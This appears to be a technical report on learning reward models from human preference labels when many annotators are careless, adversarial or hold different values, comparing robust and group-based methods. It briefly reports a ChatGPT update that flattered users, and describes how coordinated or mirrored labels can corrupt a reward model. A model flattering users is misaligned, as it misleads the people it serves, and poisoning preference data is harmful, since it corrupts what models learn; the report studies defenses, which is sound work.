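# Recovering distinct value groups from preference data when most labels may be noise

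## How annotators' choices become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, on people's judgements of its answers. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses thousands of these picks, called preference labels, to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The developer then adjusts the language model until its answers score well.

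Annotators often disagree. Some hold different values, while others click at random, misread the task or want to spoil the result. In a badly run project, this second group may outnumber everybody else. A developer who wants to respect differences in values without learning from noise has to tell the two apart, often with little evidence except the annotators' choices. This report is about whether statistical methods can do that even when most of the labels are noise.

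### From picks to scores

The modern form of the method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, then fitted a reward function to their choices. OpenAI later used the same idea to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the three steps. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers for the language model to imitate. Second, they ranked four to nine machine-written answers to each prompt, and OpenAI trained the reward model on the resulting 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Third, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm made answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

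RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it beside imitation of example answers and training on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. AI models also supply some of the preference labels. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, but people still take part. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who rate and critique ChatGPT's answers to real users' prompts, and that Anthropic also uses human review.

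The step from picks to scores usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 that works much like chess ratings. Write r₁ and r₂ for the rewards of two answers. Then

P(annotator picks answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If answer 1 has a reward of 2 and answer 2 a reward of 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that an annotator prefers answer 1. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

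Training infers rewards from annotators' picks. For each label, the developer computes the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's pick, then adds up the results. With a gap of 1, an annotator who picks answer 1 adds 0.31 to the total and one who picks answer 2 adds 1.31, so picks with a lower predicted probability influence the rewards more. The algorithm adjusts the rewards to make the total as small as possible. If 73 annotators in 100 pick answer 1, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(73/27), or about 1. Rewards of 102 and 101 would fit as well as 2 and 1. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, by saying that only reward differences are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of the same kind would reveal them.

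The last step can turn a mild preference into a near certainty. Developers normally reward the language model for high scores and penalise it for straying from its starting point. The ideal solution to that trade-off, which Liu and colleagues write out, multiplies the original odds of answer 1 over answer 2 by e^((r₁ − r₂)/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. With the same gap of 1, a language model that starts out equally likely to give either answer ends up giving answer 1 about 88% of the time if τ is 0.5. If τ is 0.1, the odds are 22,000 to one, so the chatbot almost never gives the answer that 27 annotators preferred. Some developers use direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model, but it assumes the same Bradley-Terry rule and so has the same problem.

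In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have combined to cause this, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. The company began withdrawing the update three days after it launched.

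### Four sources of a surprising label

Suppose the reward model predicts a 95% chance that an annotator will pick a long, thorough answer over a short one, but the annotator picks the short one. Why might they have chosen it?

Perhaps this person likes short answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a similar example in which one user prefers the detailed answer and another finds it too verbose. A value group is a set of people who share a stable reward function that differs from other annotators'. "Stable" means that a member of the group would choose the same way next week.

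Annotators also make mistakes. The Bradley-Terry model allows for mistakes between answers of similar quality, but it predicts that they vanish as the gap grows, and people misclick on easy questions too. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any given response was random, which keeps the predicted probability from exceeding 95% however large the gap in reward. Mistakes don't explain all the disagreement among conscientious people, however. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent.

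Carelessness, unlike a slip, is a habit, and a careless annotator's labels do not depend on the content of the answers. Outsiders can only guess from leaks how common this is. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, relays documents that Inc. magazine obtained about Scale AI, a data-labelling company that then worked for Google. By this account, contractors flooded one programme with gibberish and chatbot-written text between March 2023 and April 2024, and a former manager recalled 800 spammers joining a single team. Scale AI disputes the story and says it removed spam before anything reached customers. Much of that spam was writing, which a reviewer can recognise as nonsense, whereas a random click between two answers looks the same as a considered one.

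Annotators may also be adversarial, choosing labels to mislead the learner, alone or in coordination with others. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports that an anonymous contractor who had worked for various AI companies described both carelessness ("pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly") and sabotage (picking the worst answer on purpose). This is one person's account, so it doesn't show how common either behavior is.

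Annotators with real values can also be hostile. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study annotators who misreport their preferences to pull the model their way. They prove that a single such annotator can, in the worst case, make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad for the annotators as a whole. In their construction, a lone dissenter reports a strong preference about a feature of the answers that no annotator, including the dissenter, cares about, and gains influence over everything else. The proof covers one algorithm and a simple kind of reward function, so it shows what can happen more than what is likely to happen.

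Some cases are hard to sort. Cox also found that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work on OpenAI projects, some of which had more than ten thousand workers. If a contractor lets a chatbot choose between answers, the labels depend on the content of the answers and may be very consistent, but they aren't the contractor's own. Fifty contractors using the same chatbot could look like fifty people with the same values and so form a false group.

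You cannot tell from a single label which of these happened, and the rate at which annotators agree is not much more help. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Assume for simplicity that every pair of answers is equally hard. Annotators who all share one reward function, but make mistakes and pick the favoured answer only about 84% of the time, would produce roughly that figure. So would annotators who make no mistakes but have two different sets of values, with 84% of them always picking one answer and 16% always picking the other.

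### A thousand annotators and a mirror image

In a hypothetical project with 1,000 annotators, 250 belong to group A and share one reward function, 100 belong to group B and share another, and the other 650 are untrusted, which means that the developer can assume nothing about their labels. These numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates from a real project. The group share w is 0.25 for A and 0.10 for B, and the untrusted share u is 0.65. The untrusted annotators may include people who click at random, saboteurs and sincere people with values of their own.

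Suppose one reward model is fitted to the choices of 250 annotators in group A, 100 in group B and 650 who are untrusted. On some prompt, 90% of group A pick answer 1 and 90% of group B pick answer 2. If the untrusted annotators choose at random, answer 1 gets 225 + 10 + 325 = 560 of the 1,000 picks, and the model scores it ln(560/440) ≈ 0.24 higher than answer 2. That gap is about a ninth of the 2.2 that group A alone would have produced, and it doesn't reveal group B's opposite preference. If 90% of the untrusted annotators instead pick answer 2 on purpose, answer 1 gets only 300 picks and the gap becomes −0.85, so the model favours the answer that most of group A rejected.

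The obvious remedy is to record who gave each label and look for people who choose alike. This may yield a single answer, depending on whether the trusted annotators are a majority.

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 annotators belonged to one group. Any rival account of what that group wants would also have to fit 600 annotators, and two sets of 600 drawn from 1,000 people must share at least 200. Both accounts have to fit those 200 people, which limits how much the accounts can differ, so the developer can give one answer and bound its error.

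Group A has only 250 members, so a rival set of 250 might share no members with it. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes this problem for data that are half real and half fake. The fake half could be an exact copy of the real half, shifted some distance away, and then no method could tell which is right. In preference data, the copy can be a mirror image, with 250 of the untrusted accounts working out what a member of group A would pick on every prompt and then picking the other answer. Under Bradley-Terry, flipping every pick is equivalent to reversing the sign of every reward, so the mirror accounts are exactly as consistent as group A and fit the formula equally well.

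This dataset could have come about with group A real and the mirror fabricated, or with the mirror real and group A fabricated. The labels are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only the labels must give the same output in both, and a method that selects one group as real is wrong in one of them. Even ten times as many labels of the same kind would not make it possible to identify the real group.

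However, the damage is limited because the developer has only a few candidate groups to consider. A pool of 1,000 annotators can contain at most four separate groups of 250, or ten of 100. The argument also describes a worst case. People who click at random do not form a mirror image unless somebody coordinates them or they share a source, such as a chatbot told to choose by a fixed rule. The mirror image could also be 250 sincere people who want the opposite of what group A wants, in which case a developer who discards them as fakes excludes the real preferences of a quarter of the annotators.

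### Five views of what to do

Researchers have responded to this situation in five main ways.

1. Treat disagreement as error: assume that one reward function lies behind the labels, and estimate it in a way that withstands slips, carelessness and sabotage.
2. Fit a separate reward to each group, using a mixture model, in which every annotator belongs to one of several hidden groups; the case for this starts from the observation in *Hidden Consensus* (2026) that disagreement can reflect ambiguity and plural values as well as noise.
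3. Return a short list of candidate groups with a guarantee that at least one is close to the truth, which is what list-decodable learning offers.
4. Collect a small trusted sample, a set of labels known to come from the group of interest, and use it to choose among the candidates.
5. Check whether the labels record preferences in the first place, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, urge, since some are non-attitudes, answers from people who hold no opinion on the question.

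These views disagree more about facts than about values. Mixture models are useful only if pairwise choices can reveal which groups exist, and the mathematical results on this are partly discouraging. The guarantees behind lists and trusted samples come from problems such as estimating an average, and it is unclear how far they apply to a neural-network reward model. Disagreement could be error, plural values or the absence of any opinion, and deciding which depends on how annotators respond when asked the same question twice. Several of the views also rely on quality filters, which may remove either careless annotators or dissenters. Finally, a developer has to decide whether it is worse to build a model around a group that does not exist or to leave out one that does.

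## The case for treating disagreement as error

For many tasks, one answer is better than another, and some labels are plainly wrong. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, describe a prompt to classify a short text about a South Korean film by replying with only a number from 1 to 14. Both candidate answers began with 13, the correct number. One added only a sentence of explanation. The other rambled on, making up more texts and misclassifying some of them, yet the dataset lists it as the preferred answer. It is hard to think of values that would lead anyone to that choice.

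Even a sincere label can be an error if the annotator's job is to apply written guidelines. A contractor who finds medical disclaimers patronising may honestly prefer an answer without one, but choosing it is an error if the guidelines require a disclaimer.

There are also practical reasons to use a single reward model. In the hypothetical project with 1,000 annotators, a separate model for group B would have about a tenth of the labels to learn from, even for preferences that group B presumably shares with everyone else, such as preferring a coherent answer to gibberish. A single model is also easier to audit, since testers can compare it with one written standard. Finally, nobody has to decide which users get which model.

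Cao and colleagues cite research suggesting that 20% to 40% of the pairs in modern preference datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent, and that ten percentage points more noise can cut a chatbot's win rate by tens of points. However, a pair on which two value groups disagree would also count as inconsistent.

### Scoring annotators without an answer key

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how often each annotator is wrong when nobody knows the right answers. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the answers, then alternates between estimating each annotator's error rate from the current answers and using those rates to work out the likely answers.

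Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each label the same ten prompts. All three agree on four prompts, Ana is outvoted on one, Ben on one and Cal on four. A simplified version of the method, with one score per annotator, goes like this:

1. Take the majority's pick as correct. Ana and Ben then score 90% and Cal scores 60%.
2. Use the scores to work out how likely each pick is to be right. Where Ana was outvoted, the odds in her favour are (0.9/0.1) × (0.1/0.9) × (0.4/0.6) = 2/3, which is a 40% chance. Where Cal was outvoted, his chance is under 2%.
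3. Give each annotator a new score, the average chance that their picks were right. Ana and Ben are now at 89% and Cal has dropped to 52%, hardly better than a coin.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the scores settle. Cal's settles at 50%.

Multiplying the odds in step 2 is valid only if annotators make mistakes independently. Fifty contractors who use the same chatbot would not, and they would raise one another's scores.

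MACE, which Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, adds a model of how bad labels arise. It assumes that on each item, an annotator either gives the right answer or spams, and that spammers choose out of habit, for instance by always clicking the option on the left. The algorithm estimates how often each annotator spams and which labels they choose when they do. Hovy and colleagues found that it matched more complex systems and performed well under adversarial conditions. Other researchers have since tested it on real careless annotators, and a later extension, NUTMEG, allows the right answer to differ between groups.

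If a saboteur is right only 5% of the time, Dawid and Skene's method can use each of their labels as evidence for the opposite answer. MACE instead assumes that a spammer's labels are unrelated to the truth, so the lowest score it can give the saboteur is zero, and it then ignores their labels.

Neither calculation tests whether a right answer exists. If all ten prompts were matters of taste, and Ana and Ben happened to have the same taste, Cal would still end up at 50%.

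### Corrupted labels as outliers

Some preference datasets have only one label for each pair of answers, so a label can't be checked against another annotator's. Newer methods instead compare each label with the reward model's own prediction.

R3M, from Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, gives every label its own correction, δ:

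P(the annotator's pick) = 1 / (1 + e^−(gap + δ))

Here the gap is the reward of the answer that the annotator picked minus the reward of the other one. A large δ explains away a label that the rewards cannot account for. If corrections were free, the algorithm could explain away every label, so training charges λ for each unit of δ. This is an ℓ1 penalty, which tends to leave most corrections at exactly zero. For any given set of rewards, the best correction is

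δ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − gap, 0)

R3M therefore flags a label when the gap is below ln(1/λ − 1). When λ is 0.5, the threshold is zero, so R3M flags every label in which the annotator picked the lower-scoring answer.

Suppose 100 people compare answers X and Y. Ninety prefer X, and ten consistently and sincerely prefer Y. The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit puts X ahead by ln 9, or about 2.2, and so predicts that an annotator picks X 90% of the time. A label's residual is one minus the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice, so it is 0.1 for each pick of X and 0.9 for each pick of Y. As λ comes down from 1, R3M flags the ten dissenting labels first. At this gap, any λ between 0.1 and 0.9 flags all ten and none of the ninety.

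A flagged label stays in the data, but the flag limits how hard it pulls on the rewards. With λ at 0.5, the force of each dissenting label falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The rewards settle at a new gap of ln 17, about 2.8, and the predicted share for X rises from 90% to 94%. The last stage of training magnifies the change. If τ is 0.5, a chatbot that started out indifferent now gives X at odds of 289 to one, up from 81 to one.

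This calculation does not depend on whether the ten dissenters are careless or sincere. R3M flags every label from someone who really prefers Y, but only about half the labels from someone who clicks at random, because the rest happen to pick X and pass as clean.

Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on three simulated robots, using labels that a computer generated from the true reward and then corrupted. One kind of corruption made choices more random, especially when the options were close. Another gave too much weight to the end of each clip, and a third reversed the labels on the pairs with the largest true difference. R3M beat ordinary training in 26 of 27 comparisons, though results often varied a lot between runs. The table shows the robot's performance with reversed labels as a fraction of its performance with the true reward, first for ordinary training and then for R3M.

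| Share of labels reversed | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 → 0.90 | 0.88 → 0.92 | 0.19 → 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.75 → 0.82 | 0.15 → 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 → 0.21 | 0.21 → 0.26 | 0.08 → 0.16 |

R3M helps, but reversing the clearest quarter of the labels, far less than a majority, is enough to make both methods fail.

Bukharin and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B, a small language model, on two public datasets of human preferences. With Claude 3 Sonnet as judge, R3M raised the win rate over the starting model from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summaries. It flagged 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Claude agreed with the flagged labels less often than with the rest, which they take as a sign that R3M finds real mistakes. They may well be right, but a judge with mainstream tastes would also disagree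 with people who sincerely like an unusual kind of summary.

The theory behind R3M applies only if the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset, for example from a hundred in 10,000 to a thousand in a million. A group that makes up 10% of annotators doesn't meet this condition, because it supplies about 10% of the labels however many you collect. The theorem also sets the penalty so high that it is equivalent to λ = 1 in the rule above, at which point R3M flags nothing, so the theorem actually describes how well ordinary training copes with rare errors.

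Other sparse-corruption guarantees can be stricter still. *CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) proves that its algorithm can rank n answers even when an adversary corrupts a number of comparisons per answer proportional to n. But under Bradley-Terry the corrupted share must be below 1 in 1,024, so with 1,000 answers the guarantee does not allow even one corrupted comparison. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm tolerates much more corruption.

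### The chance that a label is correct

Latent Collective Preference Optimization, since renamed RE-PO, applies Dawid and Skene's alternation to language models. Let p be the probability that the model gives to an annotator's pick, and η the annotator's estimated reliability. Then

chance that the label is correct = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

If a label has a 0.7 chance of being correct, training counts it as 0.7 of a vote for the answer the annotator picked and 0.3 of a vote for the other. The annotator's new reliability is the average of this chance across all their labels, and the cycle starts again.

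For the ten people who prefer Y, p is 0.1. Cao and colleagues start every annotator at a reliability of 0.9, so each dissenting label has a 50% chance of being correct and counts equally for X and Y. Suppose these people dissent as sharply on everything they label and the model's predictions stay fixed. Their reliability then falls to 0.5, and the chance that their labels are correct falls to 10% in the second round and about 1% in the third. By then, a vote for Y counts almost entirely as a vote for X. An annotator who dissents only occasionally keeps a fairly high reliability, and RE-PO mostly just discounts their unusual picks.

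The main tests used datasets that do not record who gave each label, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as if they came from one annotator. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers with a reference model's, adding RE-PO to direct preference optimization raised the length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral 7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama 3 8B. A much simpler technique, slightly lowering the model's confidence in every label, beat RE-PO on this measure in two of the eight combinations of model and training method tested.

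They also used MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified human annotators, where the win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. Most annotators had reliability scores close to 1, but a minority, whom Cao and colleagues call noisy, scored much lower. The scores measure only how far people's labels depart from what the model has learned to predict, so this minority could include sincere dissenters. The win rate would not reveal that mistake, because it measures how well the chatbot suits a single judge.

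In a controlled test, Cao and colleagues took GPT-4o's labels as the truth and corrupted copies of a dataset by increasing amounts. RE-PO's estimates of reliability stayed close to the true figures. Cao and colleagues also prove that the estimates converge to the truth if the model already predicts uncorrupted preferences perfectly. This is a strong assumption, since training is supposed to find those preferences. They acknowledge that with a badly misaligned starting model, RE-PO could assign high confidence to the wrong labels.

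### Trust, ignore or invert

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, make inversion an explicit part of the method. They give each annotator a trust value t between −1 and 1 and multiply the reward gap by it:

P(annotator picks answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−t(r₁ − r₂))

At t = 1 this is ordinary Bradley-Terry. At t = 0 the annotator chooses at random, so the labels have no effect on the rewards. At t = −1 the annotator reliably picks the worse answer, so the algorithm reverses each of their labels. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use the same formula to rank a fixed list of items and report that it withstands large numbers of spammers.

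Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value in the formula leaves all its predictions unchanged. The labels therefore cannot distinguish three honest annotators and one saboteur from three saboteurs and one honest annotator. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by starting all the rewards at zero and all the annotators at equal trust. The first step of training is then in effect a vote, and the larger group gets positive trust.

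In simulations with three reliable annotators and one adversarial one, the method found the correct rewards in all 200 runs. With one reliable annotator and three adversarial ones, it found them in none. Across every possible mixture of ten reliable, random and adversarial annotators, it succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones, did little better than chance when the numbers were equal, and failed when adversarial annotators outnumbered reliable ones. Random annotators made little difference except near a tie. Success also depended heavily on the starting rewards. When these were large and random, the success rate with three reliable annotators and one adversarial one fell from 100% to 36%.

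The method also worked on simulated robots when one of four annotators was adversarial and no two annotators labelled the same pair. On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a target, the method succeeded about 85% of the time. RIME, a method that filters out suspicious labels, had roughly half that success rate, and ordinary training stayed near zero.

Inverting a group's labels is the right response to sabotage but the worst response to principled dissent. Suppose group B disagrees with group A on most prompts and so gets a trust value of −1. Then 100 members of group B, and nobody else, label a prompt about religious fasting, and 90 of them prefer answer Y to answer X. If the developer ignores group B, this prompt adds no evidence and the reward model has to extrapolate from similar ones. If the developer inverts group B's labels, the model learns to score X 2.2 higher than Y,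 as if 90 of the 100 had chosen X. Group B's members would have done better to click at random, because random labels would favor neither answer on average.

Giving group B a single negative trust value can hurt group A as well. Group B might disagree with group A on 60% of prompts and agree on the rest, where both prefer accurate answers to made-up ones. The negative value reverses all of group B's labels, including those where the groups agree, so group B's votes for accurate answers count as votes for made-up ones.

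Results from Hosseini and colleagues suggest that inverting real saboteurs' labels, instead of ignoring them, mainly saves data. On a simulated walking task where good policies score about 950, they compared teams that had an adversarial annotator with otherwise identical teams that had a random one. At 500 comparisons, inverting the adversary's labels gave its teams an average advantage of 98 points. The advantage fell to 36 points at 1,000 comparisons and was gone by 3,000. The harm from inverting a dissenting group's labels, however, does not go away as more labels come in. Unless a developer has outside evidence of sabotage, ignoring suspect labels looks like the safer choice.

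### When most labels are noise

Suppose the 650 untrusted annotators in the 1,000-person project click at random, which leaves answer 1 only 0.24 ahead on the prompt where groups A and B disagree. R3M with λ at 0.5 flags all 440 picks of answer 2 but accepts the 325 random clicks on answer 1, so the gap rises only to about 0.44. R3M evaluates each label separately, so it doesn't use the fact that someone who agreed with group A on this prompt disagreed with it on the next five.

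Methods that score people do much better in this case, as long as each person labels enough prompts. Random clickers drift towards zero trust, so the 250 members of group A can set the direction of the rewards even though they are only a quarter of the workforce. The "reliable majority" that Hosseini and colleagues require only has to outnumber the annotators who consistently oppose it, so it can be less than half of the workforce. But if group B opposes group A on most prompts, it is the largest bloc of consistent opponents, and the method would give its 100 sincere members negative trust, as it is designed to do.

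Coordinated noise, however, can reverse the result. If 350 of the 650 untrusted accounts pick the opposite of whatever group A would pick, they outnumber group A and win the opening vote. Group A then gets negative trust, and the developer trains the chatbot on the opposite of what group A wants.

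## The case for fitting a separate reward to each group

R3M, RE-PO and trust values all measure annotators against a single reward function, so they treat an annotator with different values as often wrong. The alternative is to fit several reward functions and assign each annotator to the one that best explains their choices.

### Why one reward falls short

Suppose half of a chatbot's users want explanations a child could follow and the other half want explanations written for specialists. The two groups will rank a simple and a technical answer about photosynthesis in opposite orders. If 90% of each group picks its preferred answer, a reward model fitted to one group will have a reward gap of 2.2 between the answers, and a model fitted to the other will have a gap of −2.2. A single model fitted to both groups will have a gap of zero, which matches neither group's preference.

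More data doesn't help. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that with unlimited labels, ordinary training converges on the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by group share. For rewards that are weighted sums of an answer's features, they also prove a minimum distance between the pooled reward's parameters and those of any distinctive group:

distance ≥ ε(1 − w) / 4D

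Here w is the group's share, ε measures how far the group's choices differ from other people's, and D caps the size of the features. The factor (1 − w) is 0.9 for a group with a 10% share and 0.2 for one with an 80% share, so small groups lose the most. Chakraborty and colleagues call the consequence for the finished chatbot an impossibility result. It rules out a perfect fit for every group, but one reward may still serve everyone tolerably if ε is small.

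Pooling can also give the highest reward to an answer that most annotators rank below another. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. Suppose 60 annotators rank three answers X, Z, Y and 40 rank them Z, Y, X. X is preferred to each alternative by 60% of annotators, so it scores 60%. Z is preferred to X by 40% and to Y by 100%, so it scores 70% and receives the highest reward. If the developer had left Y out of the dataset, X would have received the highest reward.

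A single reward can handle the photosynthesis example, because a reward model reads the prompt as well as the answer and can learn to prefer the simple explanation when the user mentions being ten years old. Many apparent conflicts of taste can probably be resolved this way. Separate rewards matter for conflicts that the prompt doesn't resolve, such as how bluntly to criticise somebody's poem.

### Sorting annotators, then refitting the rewards

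Developers rarely know which group an annotator belongs to. Expectation-maximization (EM) is a general method for fitting a model when part of the picture is hidden, and Dawid and Skene's algorithm is an early example. For a mixture of reward models, EM alternates between group membership and rewards:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with a slightly different reward model for each.
2. For each annotator, multiply together the probabilities that a reward model gives to all their picks. Do this with every model, and assign the annotator to the one with the highest product.
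3. Refit each reward model using only the labels of the annotators assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody changes group.

Chakraborty and colleagues use this "hard" version. In a soft version, an annotator with a 70% chance of belonging to group A gets a weight of 0.7 when the algorithm refits A's rewards and 0.3 when it refits B's.

The groups form from small initial differences between the models. If one model starts out scoring short answers slightly higher, the algorithm assigns it the annotators who choose short answers, and refitting on their labels strengthens that tendency. The algorithm can settle on a poor grouping, and it returns however many groups the developer specified, whether or not people differ. It also assumes that choices between pairs contain enough information to identify the groups, which is not always true.

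Fitting a separate reward to each group can improve predictions even when the groups are partly wrong. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters, a third of whom liked concise answers, a third detailed ones and a third technical ones. They clustered the raters by the text of the answers each had preferred. A single reward for all raters predicted 46.9% of choices, less than the 50% expected by chance, while a separate reward for each cluster predicted 67.9%. But the clusters scored only 0.44 for how well they matched the true groups, on a scale where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

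### Training for the worst-off group

A developer with several rewards can train several chatbots or look for one that suits everybody. Chakraborty and colleagues look for one, using a max-min objective that makes the lowest expected reward of any group as high as possible. At each step, their algorithm finds the group that currently gets the lowest reward and trains the chatbot on that group's reward model, with the usual penalty for straying from the starting model.

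Suppose group A gives answers X, Y and Z rewards of 3, 0 and 2, and group B gives them 0, 3 and 2. If A supplies 80% of the labels, a single pooled reward ranks X first, although B gives X a reward of 0. Max-min training chooses Z, because the lowest reward either group gives Z is 2, compared with 0 for X and Y.

This comparison needs a common scale, which the labels don't provide. Adding 100 to all of group A's rewards would fit A's labels equally well, but A would then never count as the worst-off group. The developer has to choose a zero point for each group, such as the reward of the starting model's answers, and decide whether one unit of reward means the same for both groups.

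In the first experiment, GPT-2, a small language model, wrote film reviews. The majority group, which supplied 80% of the labels, preferred positive reviews, and the minority preferred short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long-winded reviews. Max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short, so a good compromise was possible in this case.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B and tested preferences that were more directly opposed. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following instructions such as choosing the answer that an elementary school pupil could understand, or the one that only a PhD student in the field could. Each training set had 60 simulated annotators, half from each group. After four rounds of EM, the algorithm had assigned all of them to the correct group. A single reward model trained on equal groups predicted 67% of one group's choices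 and 70% of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, the single model's accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority.

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained chatbots and had GPT-4 compare the chatbots' answers with the starting model's on 50 prompts. The table gives win rates in percent. In the ten-to-one row, the minority is the second group of each pair.

| Training | Pupil | PhD student | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
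|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| One reward, ten to one | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |
| Max-min | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |

Max-min training wins in every column, but its margins over the first row are mostly small, and that row looks like the fairest comparison because the EM test also used equal groups. With 50 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about seven points. The perfect sorting is also less impressive than it sounds, because every simulated annotator followed one of two clear, opposite instructions and none clicked at random. If one cluster had been a false group, max-min training would have protected it as much as a real one.

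### Groups with too few labels

Fitting rewards separately leaves a small group's reward model with few labels to learn from. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that max-min training served a minority about as well as the majority only when the minority made up at least about 20% of the data. They therefore give the reward models a common layer, trained on everybody's labels, and a separate final layer for each group. In a test on school mathematics, the majority liked brief answers, the minority liked step-by-step ones, and both liked correct ones. With a 5% minority, sharing a layer raised the minority's average score from 0.137 to 0.288, compared with 0.415 for a chatbot trained on the true rewards. With a 20% minority, it lowered the score slightly, from 0.296 to 0.270. The researchers knew everyone's group in advance, and no annotator was careless. If most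 annotators were careless, the common layer would learn from their labels too.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces "leaky" EM, which also lets small groups use other people's labels, and which infers the groups. It assigns each person to one group, then refits each group's reward with full weight on members' labels and a small weight ν, the leak, on everyone else's. This keeps the reward from overfitting when a group temporarily shrinks to two or three people.

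Kim and colleagues tested the method on 30 simulated users who rated clips of simulated robots as good or bad. They evaluated the clusters with a silhouette score, which is higher when users' values are similar within a cluster and different between clusters. With two clusters, the method scored 0.64 and the best alternative scored 0.62. With five, the scores were 0.54 and 0.27. Not all of this advantage comes from the leak, because the method also learns to represent robot movements before it sees any ratings. Removing only the leak cut the average satisfaction of the worst-off 30% of users from 0.481 to 0.364 on one robot, but only from 0.574 to 0.565 on another. Without the pretrained representation, adding a leak made users of a third robot less satisfied.

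The method also still worked when Kim and colleagues altered 16% or 28% of the ratings. However, they applied this noise to all users, so everybody's ratings remained mostly informative. If 65% of annotators instead click at random, a leak can do harm. In the hypothetical 1,000-person project, suppose the algorithm has correctly identified the 100 members of group B, and ν is 0.1. The other 900 annotators together then carry as much weight as 90 members. On the prompt where 90% of B pick answer 2, 90% of A pick answer 1 and the rest choose at random, B's model should put answer 2 ahead by 2.2. The leak reduces that lead to 0.65, while a leak of 0.01 would reduce it only to 1.8.

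### When the labels are anonymous

EM sorts people into groups using all of each person's labels together, so the data must record which labels came from the same person. Many datasets don't. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that without this information, no method that minimises a total loss over the labels can consistently estimate how much rewards vary between people.

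One response is to stop modelling groups of people. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines four reward "experts" in proportions that depend on the robot clip, not on the annotator. It had the best average results in three sets of robot tasks with real crowdsourced labels. But a developer cannot use it to find out which annotators share values, or whether any do.

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) proposes P3L, a method that looks for directions of preference instead of groups. It represents each robot clip as a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected clip from the chosen one. Principal component analysis then finds the main directions in which these differences vary, such as speed or staying in lane. P3L weights these directions to match a new user's answers to some comparisons.

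Kalra and colleagues compared a version that used the identity of each labeller with one that did not. With four possible kitchen tasks, the version without identities correctly predicted 72% of a new user's choices, against 78% with identities and 55% for a single reward. Despite the small difference between 72% and 78%, the robot completed the user's preferred task only 5% of the time without identities, against 66% with them. With two possible tasks, the figures were 33% and 83%.

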